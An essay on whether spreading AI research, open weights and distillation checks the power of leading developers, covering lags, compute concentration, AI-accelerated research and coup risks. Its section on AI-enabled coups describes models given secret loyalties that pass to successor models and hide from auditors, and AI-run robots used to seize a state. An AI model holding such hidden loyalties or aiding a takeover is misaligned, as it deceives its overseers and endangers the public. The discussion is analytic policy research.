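# Spreading AI research as a check on the power of leading developers

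## What is being spread, and whose power it is meant to check

Diffusion is the spread of AI methods, code, models or access from those who first have them to others. It happens when a company publishes a paper, posts a model for download, sells online access to a system or loses an engineer to a competitor. Some researchers, companies and officials want more diffusion because they fear concentration of power, in which a few people or organizations gain control over markets, governments or force that others cannot contest. They argue that a company or state might gain such control if it alone has the best AI, and that this lead is harder to keep when everyone else can read the methods and run nearly equal models. Opponents answer that careless and hostile users can also get a released model.

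The dispute is about developers' relative positions. A frontier leader is a company or state whose best AI systems match or nearly match the most capable in existence. A follower is a developer that reaches the leader's earlier level some months later, partly by using what the leader made available. The delay is called the lag. When followers become stronger relative to leaders, power may become less concentrated, and this reduction in concentration is called the leveling benefit. A release that made every developer twice as good, including the leader, would speed up AI without necessarily making power less concentrated.

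### What can be copied and what cannot

Software and knowledge of algorithms are what economists call non-rival goods, meaning that one laboratory's use of a training method doesn't leave less of it for others. The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew on this in his 2017 paper *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* to argue that releasing existing AI research would spread current techniques at little cost. Ideas also spread without any decision to release them, because researchers and interns take what they know to new employers.

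In *Clopen AI*, an essay on which parts of AI research to share, Krakovna (2016) judged papers and data less dangerous to release than code, because outsiders find it hard to rebuild the code from them. Even a neural network that a paper describes in full can be hard to reproduce, since the results depend on settings the original team found by trial and error.

Trained weights shorten the path much more. They are the numbers a model learns during training, which determine its output for a given input. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, points out that anyone who can download the weights gets the model without paying to develop it. The recipient can also fine-tune the model, or train it a little further on their own data, with far less computing power than the original training took. The original developer cannot supervise any of this or take the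 weights back.

Paid access gives away the least. Customers send requests to models such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT, which run on machines the developer controls. The developer can refuse a customer or change the terms. Paid access still gives something away, because customers can collect a model's answers and train another model on them, which is called distillation.

People often call any downloadable model "open source", but the difference between open-weight and fully open-source models matters for questions of power. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, usually without access to its training data. A fully open-source model also comes with its data and training code, so that others can replicate it. Lambert, who helped build one of the fully open model families, classified several models in a guest lecture at Harvard, *Open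 Language Models* (2026). He listed Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI's Kimi as open-weight, and his fully open examples included Pythia, from the research group EleutherAI, and OLMo, from the institute Ai2. Nvidia's Nemotron models fall in between, with much but not all of their data public. Mozilla, which campaigns for open software, examined sixteen notable open releases in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) and found that none provided the information about training data that the official open-source definition requires.

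Someone who has only the weights can use and adapt this year's model, but cannot rebuild it from scratch or learn from it everything needed to build the next one. They therefore depend on the company to keep releasing models. Licenses can increase this dependence. Lambert's examples range from permissive licenses, which let people modify and sell a model freely, to the custom licenses of Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Meta's Muse Spark Open, which require a separate agreement from firms that sell access to the model and have more than $20 million in revenue. Courts have tested few of these conditions.

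Unlike research results, chips, electricity and the working hours of skilled staff can't be used by two developers at once. Bostrom expected that if every developer had the same algorithms, the main remaining differences would be in computing power and data. Effective compute is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the methods that use it. Suppose a leader has ten times as many chips as a follower and a secret method that gets twice as much out of each one. The leader then has twenty times the follower's effective compute. Publishing the method reduces the ratio to ten, and the remaining gap is due to hardware.

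A few companies own most of that hardware. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, estimated that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. In 2017, Bostrom described computing power as fairly widely distributed and thought one company was more likely to gain a runaway advantage from an algorithmic breakthrough than from owning most of the world's machines. Ownership is still divided among several companies, and those with the best models don't necessarily have the most chips. In May 2026, Epoch AI found a great deal of AI computing power that the top developers were not using, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's computing power was growing faster than the world total. Even so, on these figures, a policy of sharing every algorithm would move influence toward a small group of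 very large firms that own data centers, some of which are also leading AI developers.

### Who receives it

Of the developers who receive published research, fast followers matter most for reducing the leading developers' advantage. They have enough staff and chips to turn a published method into a competing model within months. The prominent examples are Moonshot AI and DeepSeek, both Chinese. Both also release their models' weights, so what they learn passes on to others.

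Some of the companies that release models are themselves very large. Amazon (2026) introduced an open-weight model called Ergo on December 1, explaining that customers want control over their AI, including the ability to run it on their own hardware or adapt it to their own data. The release makes customers less dependent on any closed developer. But Amazon is one of the five companies that own most AI chips, and anyone who downloads Ergo still needs a large machine to run it.

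Universities and small firms can rarely afford to train a large model from scratch, so a free one lets them do research they could not otherwise attempt. But CSET notes that access to the weights alone may limit experiments on how different training methods change a model. Those experiments need fully open models, such as Pythia, a set of models in a range of sizes built for this kind of research.

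Governments feature in this debate both as producers of open models and as rivals that could benefit from them. Mozilla reports that a public consortium in Switzerland trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and code. CSET is concerned that rival states can adopt American open models and so get around part of the American limits on chip exports.

The last group is individuals and small communities. Mozilla describes a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech models for the Māori language, and East African farmers who diagnose diseased cassava leaves with a model small enough to run on a phone without a signal. These are real gains in independence, but they have little to do with restraining a frontier leader. Models that are free to download can also be expensive to run. In Mozilla's survey of 1,411 developers, 27% named the cost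 of computing and infrastructure as a difficulty, more than named any other.

### Where the argument comes from

People wanted to share software before they worried about leading AI developers. Lambert traces this wish to two movements. The free software movement has argued since 1985 that users should control their own computing, and the open source movement has made the more practical argument since 1998 that openness is a better way to build programs.

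The founders of OpenAI turned the idea into an argument about the balance of power. Their founding statement of December 11, 2015 (OpenAI, 2015) described a nonprofit with $1 billion in commitments. It would share any patents with the world, strongly encourage its researchers to publish, and work for AI "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". A day later, MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted that sentence from OpenAI's website with a different ending, "as is possible safely". Much of the disagreement since has been over what "safely" should rule out.

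Elon Musk, one of the two chairs, gave the reasoning in an interview that Bostrom quotes. He said the best defense against misuse was to "empower as many people as possible to have AI", because then no person or small group could have a superpower that others lacked. The interviewer, Steven Levy, asked whether this would also empower a Dr. Evil. Sam Altman, the other chair, replied that most people are good and together contain the bad ones, and that many AIs would likewise stop the occasional bad actor. Altman's reply depends on a further assumption, that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. This could be false even if Musk was right that wide access keeps anyone from getting far ahead.

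Within a week, Alexander (2015) objected in *Should AI Be Open?*, a blog essay that reproduces the exchange with Levy. He imagined a race between a Dr. Good, who tests an AI for as long as safety requires, and a Dr. Amoral, who does not bother. If Dr. Good publishes the designs before finishing the tests, Dr. Amoral runs them first, so the most careless person in the world decides when the AI is first run. Alexander granted that openness would do some good if AI improved slowly and stayed easy to control. But he doubted that the founders had shown much of a danger for openness to prevent, because governments tend to notice when a company grows strong enough to challenge them, and can break it up. Bostrom later argued that openness makes it less likely that one developer monopolizes the benefits of advanced AI, but also makes the race to develop it closer.

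By October 2026 the supporters of open models were a mixed company. Lambert's lecture sorted their reasons under four heads:

- Capitalism. Investors want to protect the firms they own from dependence on a closed supplier, and large companies want whatever their customers buy alongside their own products to be cheap.
- Scientific progress and understanding, the reason Lambert gives for himself.
- Limits on the concentration of power. Lambert puts this as a question about how anyone could trust one group to govern the technology safely.
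- Freedom, the older conviction that nobody is entitled to control so powerful a tool in the first place.

Only the concern about concentrated power depends on how the gap between leaders and followers changes. A professor who needs open weights to study how models work has a good reason to want them even if the leader keeps pulling further ahead. Someone who thinks control of the technology is illegitimate will want it shared whatever happens to the gap. So the popularity of open models, or their usefulness to science, is weak evidence that they check anybody's power.

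### The argument in four premises

Stripped of the other motives, the case for diffusion as a check on power has four premises.

1. A large lead gives its holder dangerous power. The extreme case is exclusive access, a situation in which only a small group can use AI capabilities that confer decisive advantages. High test scores are not yet power. The holder has to turn them into money, force or political control before anyone steps in, and Alexander's point about governments is a reason to doubt that this would be easy.
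2. Diffusion narrows the lead. For this, followers must gain more from what spreads than the leader does, and gain it soon enough to matter. They have to manage it without the leader's chips, and while the leader reads everyone else's papers too.
3. A narrower lead restrains the holder. A competitor a few months behind must be able to do something about the leader's conduct, such as take away its customers or supply a government that wants to defend itself. A small gap between two companies that would behave equally badly may restrain neither.
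4. The restraint is worth the capability that diffusion gives to less careful actors. Caution is how much a developer or user spends, delays or forgoes to avoid serious harm, and the same download reaches people with a great deal of it and people with none. The cost to count is marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what existing models and other tools already make possible.

The argument depends on all of these premises, and what makes one more plausible can make another less so. As AI becomes more powerful, it becomes more alarming for one company to have it alone, but also for a careless stranger to have a copy. Anyone who defends diffusion by stressing how much a monopolist could do with advanced AI is therefore also implying that diffusion is more dangerous. The premises are also matters of degree. A release might narrow a lead by a few weeks and restrain the leader slightly, and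 whether that is enough depends on how much danger that release adds.

### Leaders and followers in December 2026

The leading developers are American companies. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026), a ranking by an independent testing firm, placed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first in mid-November and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second, with Google's Gemini 4 Carbon next. The strongest open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, is Chinese. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) placed it about three months behind the best closed models on December 3, and Amazon's Ergo, the strongest American open-weight model, about six months behind. Those figures compare public releases, and the leaders may have had equally good models in private earlier. The gap also depends on the test. When Artificial Analysis (2026) moved most of its index to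 private questions and answers in October, the best open-weight model went from 3 points behind the leader to 12. The imbalance is larger in hardware. The United States has acquired 72% of the AI computing power added worldwide since 2022, according to an Epoch AI estimate reported by a Taiwanese news service in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026). China has about 18% of the world's AI chips but only about 10% of the computing power, because it relies more on weaker chips.

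## How a lead in AI could become lasting power

A technical lead could become lasting power if its holder used it to do something that others would normally stop, such as seizing a government, and nobody caught up in time to resist. One line of research is about how AI could help a small group take over a state, and another is about how a lead could grow until no one else has comparable AI.

### Seizing a state without other people's help

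In the podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson, a researcher at the institute Forethought, explained to Filan why nobody can take over a country alone. Drawing on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, he described a military coup as a contest over expectations. Soldiers do not want to fight one another, so each tends to obey whoever the others seem likely to obey. Plotters therefore capture the radio station and announce that the army already supports them. If nobody contradicts the announcement, soldiers act on it and it becomes true. A tenth of an army can win this way, even if most of the rest preferred the old government.

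The plotters still need that tenth, and afterwards they need the rest of society to keep working. In Ghana, a military government met such widespread discontent that it eventually handed power back. In an executive coup, which Davidson illustrates with Venezuela, an elected leader removes the checks on their power one by one. That leader also needs supporters and has to give them reasons they can accept.

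Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025), which Davidson wrote with Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that sufficiently advanced AI would end this dependence on other people. The report concerns AI that surpasses the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and breaking into computers, and that can run robots in place of soldiers. AI was far less capable than that when the report came out. The report identifies three risk factors: singular loyalties, secret loyalties and exclusive access.

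A singular loyalty, which is open obedience to one person, can arise without anyone planning a coup. A head of state who commands the armed forces can plausibly ask for robots that follow orders. If war is looming, the designers may never decide what the robots should do when an order is illegal. Human soldiers can refuse such an order, and officials can resign over it or tell a journalist.

An AI with a secret loyalty appears to serve the army or ministry that bought it, but works for somebody else, most likely an executive of the company that built it. Building one in 2025 would have taken so much technical work that someone would probably have noticed. If AI systems did all of the company's research, the chief executive could tell them to build the loyalty into the next generation of models. That generation would pass it on to its successors, until a military bought one of them.

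People with exclusive access to the best AI may be able to outmaneuver their opponents even if the army and the government use no AI. Exclusive access also makes the two kinds of loyalty easier to arrange, because an executive with the best AI could hide a loyalty from auditors with weaker tools.

Three of the report's paths to a coup require an army that already relies on AI. Its robots might obey the head of state by design, obey their developer in secret, or be hacked by someone whose AI is much better than the defenders'. Hacking becomes easier if one company's AI designed most of the robots, because they may then share the same flaws. In a fourth path, which needs no such army, someone with exclusive access secretly designs and manufactures weapons, using machines for work that once took many people, any of whom could have revealed the plan. AI could also help with older methods of gaining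 power, by planning election campaigns, watching opponents and finding gaps in a constitution.

The fourth path is relevant to Alexander's doubt, in 2015, that a company could grow strong enough to challenge a government without the government breaking it up. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a company automates its own research and then most other work, raises trillions of dollars and builds factories full of robots. When the government tries to break the company up, its chief executive orders the robots to make an army of small drones. The scenario describes how a government could act too late, but it isn't evidence that one would. Much of what happens before the drones, including the fundraising and the factories, would be hard to hide, and ordinary law could still work during that time.

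### Why the best AI might end up in few hands

Exclusive access is less likely if many developers can build equally good AI. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) examines whether the market would allow that. A developer has to pay for training before it has any customers, but serving each additional customer costs little, so the largest seller has the lowest training cost per customer. The same model can also copyedit, write code and give health advice, so its developer can spread the cost of training across many industries.

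The cost of training AI models has grown quickly. Korinek and Vipra cite estimates that the computing power used to train Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023 cost $130 million, and that spending on computing for the most advanced models roughly tripled each year. At that rate, $130 million would become nearly $4 billion in three years. If the market stayed the same size, it could support fewer and fewer developers, and might become what economists call a natural monopoly, in which one firm can serve everyone more cheaply than several could. Skilled staff also prefer to work where the chips are, which further favors the largest developers.

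The market has grown, however. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration* (Todd, 2026) reports that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8-fold in 2026. If training costs have kept to their earlier trend, revenue has grown faster than they have, and the market can now support more developers than before. But the growth was uneven. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold, and a company with more revenue can buy more computing power for its next model.

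Korinek and Vipra also saw one large lead disappear. Their first draft, from September 2023, described GPT-4 as well ahead of every other model. At the end of that year, OpenAI and Microsoft, whose products ran on OpenAI's models, received 69% of spending on generative AI. By November 2024, sixteen developers had models that surpassed the original GPT-4, and several of these models were free to download. Elon Musk's company xAI had reached third place in a popular ranking within 17 months of its founding. Prices barely covered the cost of running the models.

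Such fierce competition can still end in concentration. Korinek and Vipra compared it to the early years of internet platforms, when many companies lost money for years until one or a few survivors could charge what they liked. They thought AI differed in some ways. For example, a social network becomes more valuable to each member as others join, but a chatbot user gains little from having more users.

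A dominant AI company of this sort would at first resemble other dominant technology companies, which can overcharge customers and favor their own products but have no military power. Korinek and Vipra expect the resemblance to end if AI can do any mental work that people do. The market for AI would then be the whole economy, and whoever controlled it would have political and social influence as well.

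Governments could also reduce the number of developers directly. Forethought notes that a commission of the US Congress has already called for a national AI project modeled on the Manhattan Project. Merging the leading developers into one project for security could give it a lead of many years. Any leader could protect its position by buying up chips, lobbying for restrictions on its competitors or even sabotaging them.

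### AI that does AI research

A lead could also grow through what Korinek and Vipra call an "intelligence feedback loop", in which the developer with the best internal model uses it to build the next one faster. The leader then moves further ahead each time, as long as improvements do not become harder to find too quickly. Their evidence in 2024, that AI wrote more than a quarter of Google's new code, was modest.

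The evidence from 2026 is much stronger. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had from 2021 to 2025. Research output need not have grown by as much. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, which evaluates AI models, applied several standard economic models to the figure. Assuming that the code was as good as before, all of them implied that coding agents had more than doubled what a researcher could produce, though others at METR disagreed.

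The disagreement is partly about bottlenecks. Suppose coding took half of a researcher's time and every project needed code and other work in fixed proportions. Even instant coding would then only double the researcher's output and the amount of code. An eightfold rise in code therefore means either that researchers have found ways to use more code in place of other work, or that much of the extra code is worth less. A reply to Kwa leaned toward the second explanation, on the grounds that easier coding lets a team test more ideas but doesn't make good ideas much more frequent.

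METR then tried to measure the result directly, spending eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. The estimated speedup ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. METR tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the current acceleration. Mowshowitz stressed in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that METR had seen no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration.

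These figures support the first half of the feedback argument, that AI speeds up the company that has it. They do not establish that the leader pulls away, which is the second half, because followers have AI researchers too. Some arithmetic shows how much the outcome depends on the followers. In this example, capability is measured in months of progress at the old pace, and a leader three months ahead doubles its speed for a year.

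| Follower's new speed | Gap in capability after a year | Time the follower then needs to reach the leader's level |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 15 months of old progress | 15 months |
| 1.8 times the old pace | 5.4 months of old progress | 3 months |
| 2 times the old pace | 3 months of old progress | 1.5 months |

The leader pulls away if the follower gets no help from AI, while the lag halves if the follower gets the same help. In the middle row, the follower is still three months behind, as it was at the start, but the difference in what the two models can do has nearly doubled. A leader's advantage can therefore grow even when the lag holds steady at, for example, the three months or so that Raschka measured for the best open-weight model.

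Outsiders may also struggle to see how fast a leader is moving. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the same report put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. When METR published its findings, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the company's explanation that the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

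### Whether improvements stay with one developer

Long before there was any such evidence, the economist Robin Hanson argued that the spread of improvements would decide whether a lead in AI became lasting power. In 2008 he debated the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expected what he called "FOOM". *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes a definition of the term as a jump in one AI's ability, within weeks or hours, that leaves it far more capable than anything else around.

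Hanson (2008), in *Engelbart as UberTool*, answered with the case of Douglas Engelbart, who understood in the 1960s that computers could help people build better computer tools and led a skilled team that did so. In 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. If any small group could have improved its own tools until it left everyone else behind, this one was a good candidate, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson concluded that useful tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and that the small ones usually come from a wide community of builders and users.

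Yudkowsky thought AI systems would be unable to draw on such a community because their designs differed too much. Two systems looking at the same apple, he wrote, would think in what amounted to different languages, so each would find it easier to learn everything afresh than to borrow from the others. Hanson replied in "Shared AI Wins" (December 2008) that new technologies generally begin with many incompatible designs and then settle on a common one. He argued that groups sharing a standard can accumulate one another's improvements and usually beat loners who start from scratch.

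Hanson's view on this point has held up well. Today's language models all descend from one design, the Transformer, which researchers at Google developed, and the sixteen developers that overtook GPT-4 were building on shared ideas. Another claim in the essay has held up less well. Hanson called it "pure fantasy" that raw data and the right architecture could produce human-level intelligence, but developers have since made great progress by training on huge amounts of ordinary text. Hanson could answer that this text is the human heritage he said AI would have to inherit.

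Hanson's *Two draft papers*, an earlier message to a mailing list, set out two conditions for one project to gain a runaway lead in isolation. The project must have a much better way of producing knowledge, and sharing knowledge inside it must be vastly easier than sharing it outside. A modest difference isn't enough. A person shares ideas within their own head far more easily than with other people, yet one person's discoveries are tiny compared with those of the whole economy.

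Developers' own choices can bring that condition closer. A company that runs many copies of a research model can pass a discovery from one copy to all the others at once, and secrecy makes sharing with outsiders harder. Korinek and Vipra write that most AI companies published their findings quite freely until ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and that competition then ended the practice. So Hanson's reasoning supports expecting rough equality only while ideas keep leaking. Hanson himself concluded in 2008 that anyone who fears one competitor will dominate should favor whatever keeps winners close to losers, including leaks of information and shared standards.

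In *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011*, a summary of his position followed by readers' comments, Hanson still doubted that any one team could find an innovation powerful enough to take it from tiny to ruling the world within a few weeks. Events since then give his doubt some support. Leads have lasted months, many companies have contributed to progress, and even METR's high estimate of 2.9 times is far short of decades of progress in a week.

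One commenter pointed out that the argument does not cover a state that begins with a large share of the world's researchers and can keep secrets. The United States tested a nuclear weapon four years before the Soviet Union did, and a four-year lead in human-level AI would be very long. The leading AI companies are not tiny teams either. Even if the sceptics are right about Yudkowsky's timescale of weeks or hours, a slower lead, held for a year or two by an already powerful organization, could still be dangerous.

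### What wider access would and would not fix

Spreading AI research most directly reduces one project's exclusive access to capabilities that other projects lack. Hacking, political strategy and propaganda are contests, so the advantage AI gives one side depends on what the other side has. If defenders have AI about as good as the attacker's, they can find and repair many of the same flaws first. An opposition party with an equally good AI adviser is harder to outmaneuver. This is why Forethought advises developers to share capabilities with several independent groups. Korinek and Vipra suggest breaking the feedback loop by making companies share research results and by giving outsiders quick access to the best tools, though they also warn about safety.

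But the help arrives late. Forethought observed in 2025 that companies already used new models internally for months before releasing them. It expected companies to hold back the most dangerous abilities for longer, as Anthropic has since done by restricting the release of Claude Mythos. When progress is fast, a model that was the best six months ago may be a poor defense against today's best.

Diffusion has much less effect on who controls the newest model inside the leading company. In 2025, many employees could use versions of the newest models with few restrictions. Forethought expects fewer employees to have this access as models become more dangerous and AI takes over the researchers' work. A chief executive could then demand unrestricted access that colleagues no longer have. A strong open-weight model elsewhere limits the executive's advantage over people outside the company, but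 it gives the company's staff no say in what the executive does.

Having more companies also means having more chief executives who could attempt a coup. In its report, Forethought judges that a single leading project would make a coup significantly more likely, but that a serious risk remains with several equally capable companies. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, told Rodriguez in an interview that if one to five companies each run a million copies of their one to three smartest models, about ten minds would decide almost everything. Millions of copies with the same loyalty do not check one another as millions of people would.

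Wider access helps least with the problem of AI systems that are loyal to a particular person or group. Better tools could help auditors look for secret loyalties in a model, but auditors also need access to that model's internal workings, its training data and preferably the code that trained it. A competitor's published model doesn't provide any of these. Having more suppliers may even make it easier for a head of state to get obedient robots, since only one supplier has to agree.

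Forethought recommends that armed forces use AI from several independent projects so that no single developer controls all of it. This could still leave a country open to a coup. In the interview with Filan, Davidson said that a plotter would need only about 10% of military AI systems to be secretly loyal, provided the other 90% did nothing in a constitutional crisis. If five companies each supplied a fifth of an army's robots, one disloyal company would have twice that share. Splitting the contracts would then protect the country only if the other four companies' robots resisted.

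## How research and models reach followers, and how long it takes

Sharing AI narrows a lead only if followers can build a comparable model from what they receive before the leader moves far ahead again. They may receive a nearly finished product, such as trained weights, or learn only that a competitor has done something new and have to work out the method themselves.

### What followers get from each route

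Showing that something is possible helps followers even when the method stays secret. In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first reasoning model, which works through a problem step by step before it answers. OpenAI kept the training method secret, but several companies had reasoning models of their own within months, and DeepSeek released R1 just over four months later. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) calls this a "four minute mile" effect, in which developers put more effort into something once another developer has shown it can be done. Similarly, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months and with little public information. Going second can also take less computing power. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took about a tenth as much as training o1, though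 its figure for o1 is a guess.

A paper describes the method, but followers still have to run many experiments to make it work. MiniMax and Zhipu AI, two Chinese developers, use far more computing power on experiments than on the final training of their models, even though they can read whatever others publish. Published code saves more work because followers can run it straight away, but they still need data and chips and have to train a new model. If that takes three months, the leader can keep improving in the meantime.

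Employees who change jobs bring knowledge that papers leave out, such as which promising ideas failed. Followers benefit only if enough of these people join them. Researchers have left OpenAI for Mistral AI, a smaller French developer, but others have gone from universities and small companies to the leaders, who pay more. According to Epoch AI, a junior research scientist earns around $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. After adjusting for the cost of living, OpenAI and Anthropic still pay about twice as much.

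Followers can use an open-weight model as soon as it is released, either as part of their own systems or to generate training data for another model. Fortune (2026) reports that Cursor, an American company that makes programming tools, used one of the Chinese Kimi models to help build its coding agent Composer 2. Thinking Machines, an American startup, used Kimi K2.5 to generate some of the early training data for its own model, Inkling.

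### Distillation

Thinking Machines was using a form of distillation. A developer collects a large set of questions, sends them to an existing model (the teacher), throws out the poor answers, and trains a new model (the student) to produce the rest. In the original version, the student learned from the probabilities the teacher gave to every possible next word. Companies that sell access to closed models usually return only text, and people now use "distillation" for training on text alone.

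Distillation needs little data. About 4 billion tokens, or short pieces of text, are enough to distill R1, and Epoch AI notes that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from conversations with Claude. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's answers.

DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family, and the results show how much of a larger model's ability a student can keep. The table gives the smaller models' scores on a mathematics competition (AIME), a broader set of mathematics problems (MATH) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA).

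| Model | Parameters in use at a time | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

R1 has 671 billion parameters, of which it uses 37 billion at a time. The largest student is about a twentieth of R1's total size and kept most of its ability. The smallest did well on MATH but scored less than half as high as R1 on the other two tests, and its GPQA score was not far above the 25% that guessing would give.

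The saving in computing power is harder to estimate. Distillation seemed to reduce the computing power needed several-fold on GPQA and a hundredfold or more on MATH. Epoch AI distrusted these results because they varied so much, so it looked at broader sets of tests. In one case, Olmo 3, a fully open model, beat the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens. Its developers combined distillation with other improvements, so distillation accounts for at most a sixfold saving. From this and similar evidence, Epoch AI tentatively concluded that distillation makes followers several times as efficient.

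The efficiency followers gain from distillation probably isn't enough to offset the leaders' advantage in hardware. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. If distillation made a follower three times as efficient and did nothing for the leader, a tenfold gap in effective compute would shrink to about 3.3-fold.

Student models also tend to be worse than their teachers at recalling facts, and may do better on well-known tests than on other work. Reasoning models learn largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and training strengthens whatever led to correct ones. A follower that wants strong reasoning on many kinds of tasks therefore still has to create practice problems and pay to train on them.

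### Kimi K3, a follower that shares its own work

Moonshot began selling access to Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026 and released the weights eleven days later. K3 was the largest open-weight model so far, with 2.8 trillion parameters, more than four times as many as R1. Much of its network consists of 896 parts called experts, and it uses 16 of them for each token. It therefore uses only 104 billion parameters per token, according to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026), a paper on how language model design affects abilities.

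Moonshot also published K3's design. Language models use a step called attention to relate each word to earlier ones, and ordinary attention takes more computation as the text gets longer. In 69 of K3's 93 layers, Moonshot replaced ordinary attention with Kimi Delta Attention, which keeps a running summary of fixed size. The other 24 layers can still look up anything earlier in the text, using a version of multi-head latent attention, a technique published by DeepSeek, another Chinese developer. Moonshot had already tried nearly the same mixture in a much smaller model. By Moonshot's own figures, which the research firm SemiAnalysis lists, the new attention method lets K3 generate text up to 6.3 times faster when the input is a million tokens long. Because Moonshot published its additions too, anyone with enough chips can test them.

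People disagree about how much K3 relied on American models. Moonshot has not disclosed any use of Claude's answers in training it. The blogger ignacyr (2026), in *Being Second Best In the AGI Race Just Got Way Cheaper*, noted that K3 called itself Claude about 15% of the time and took this as a clue that Moonshot had used them. This is weak evidence, because K3 could have picked up the name from the many conversations with Claude copied onto the internet. Even if Moonshot did use Claude's answers, they would not explain K3's new attention method or replace the work of training so large a model.

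Moonshot AI conceded in its *Kimi K3* announcement that the model was weaker overall than Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. K3 came close on some tests, and *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) places it second only to Fable 5 on a test of office work by AI agents. K3 cost $15 per million output tokens, less than a third of Fable's $50 but about seventeen times the price of DeepSeek V4. Investors disagreed about how much such a model threatened the leaders' profits.

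Few people can run K3 themselves. Its weights take up 1.56 terabytes, according to Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models. That is about four and a half bits per parameter, so Moonshot had already compressed them heavily. The company recommends running the model on at least 64 AI chips. Analysts cited by Outlook Business expect few users to run it on their own machines.

Most customers will therefore reach K3 through Moonshot or a cloud company. Moonshot's license for K2, a year earlier, only required very large products to display the model's name. K3's license requires large resellers to make an agreement with Moonshot, and the revenue limit is so low that, according to the newsletter Interconnected, almost all cloud companies that resell models exceed it. A company with its own data center can still download K3 and use it without Moonshot's help, but a small firm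 that rents access from one of these cloud companies depends on that company's agreement with Moonshot.

Users with modest hardware also wait longer for a given level of ability. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the frontier within a year. In Mozilla's September 2026 comparison, the best model that could run on one server scored ten points below the top model on the Artificial Analysis index, and the best that could run on a single chip scored twenty-three points below it.

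### Routes that are closing or reopening

Korinek and Vipra observed that leading developers have published less since ChatGPT appeared. Anthropic's cuts to METR's findings are a recent example of this. Followers now see more demonstrations of new results, with less explanation of how they were achieved.

A leader can also withhold the demonstration, or at least the chance to study it closely. In April 2026, Anthropic gave access to Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organizations that defend software, because the model could build sophisticated attacks on its own. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic report, explains that the company wanted to give defenders a head start. The restriction also kept followers from distilling the model, since they could not collect its answers. Even so, within five months Zhipu AI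 released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that could also build complete attacks.

The supply of open weights depends on a few companies, and several have changed course. In July 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, published the essay "Open Source AI is the Path Forward". But in April 2026 Meta offered its new model, Muse Spark, only through its own service. It later returned to open weights with Muse Spark Open. Alibaba has released the weights of many Qwen models but has kept others, including Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus, on hosted services. Baidu had been committed to closed models but then released ERNIE 4.5 openly, citing DeepSeek's example.

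These were business decisions, and a company can decide differently for each new model. Followers can still use the versions they have already downloaded.

Governments can also block a route. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban on Chinese open models in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. A ban would have hurt American companies that build on the Chinese model Kimi, but developers elsewhere could have kept using it. Export controls on chips leave the models available but make it harder for Chinese developers to act on what they learn.

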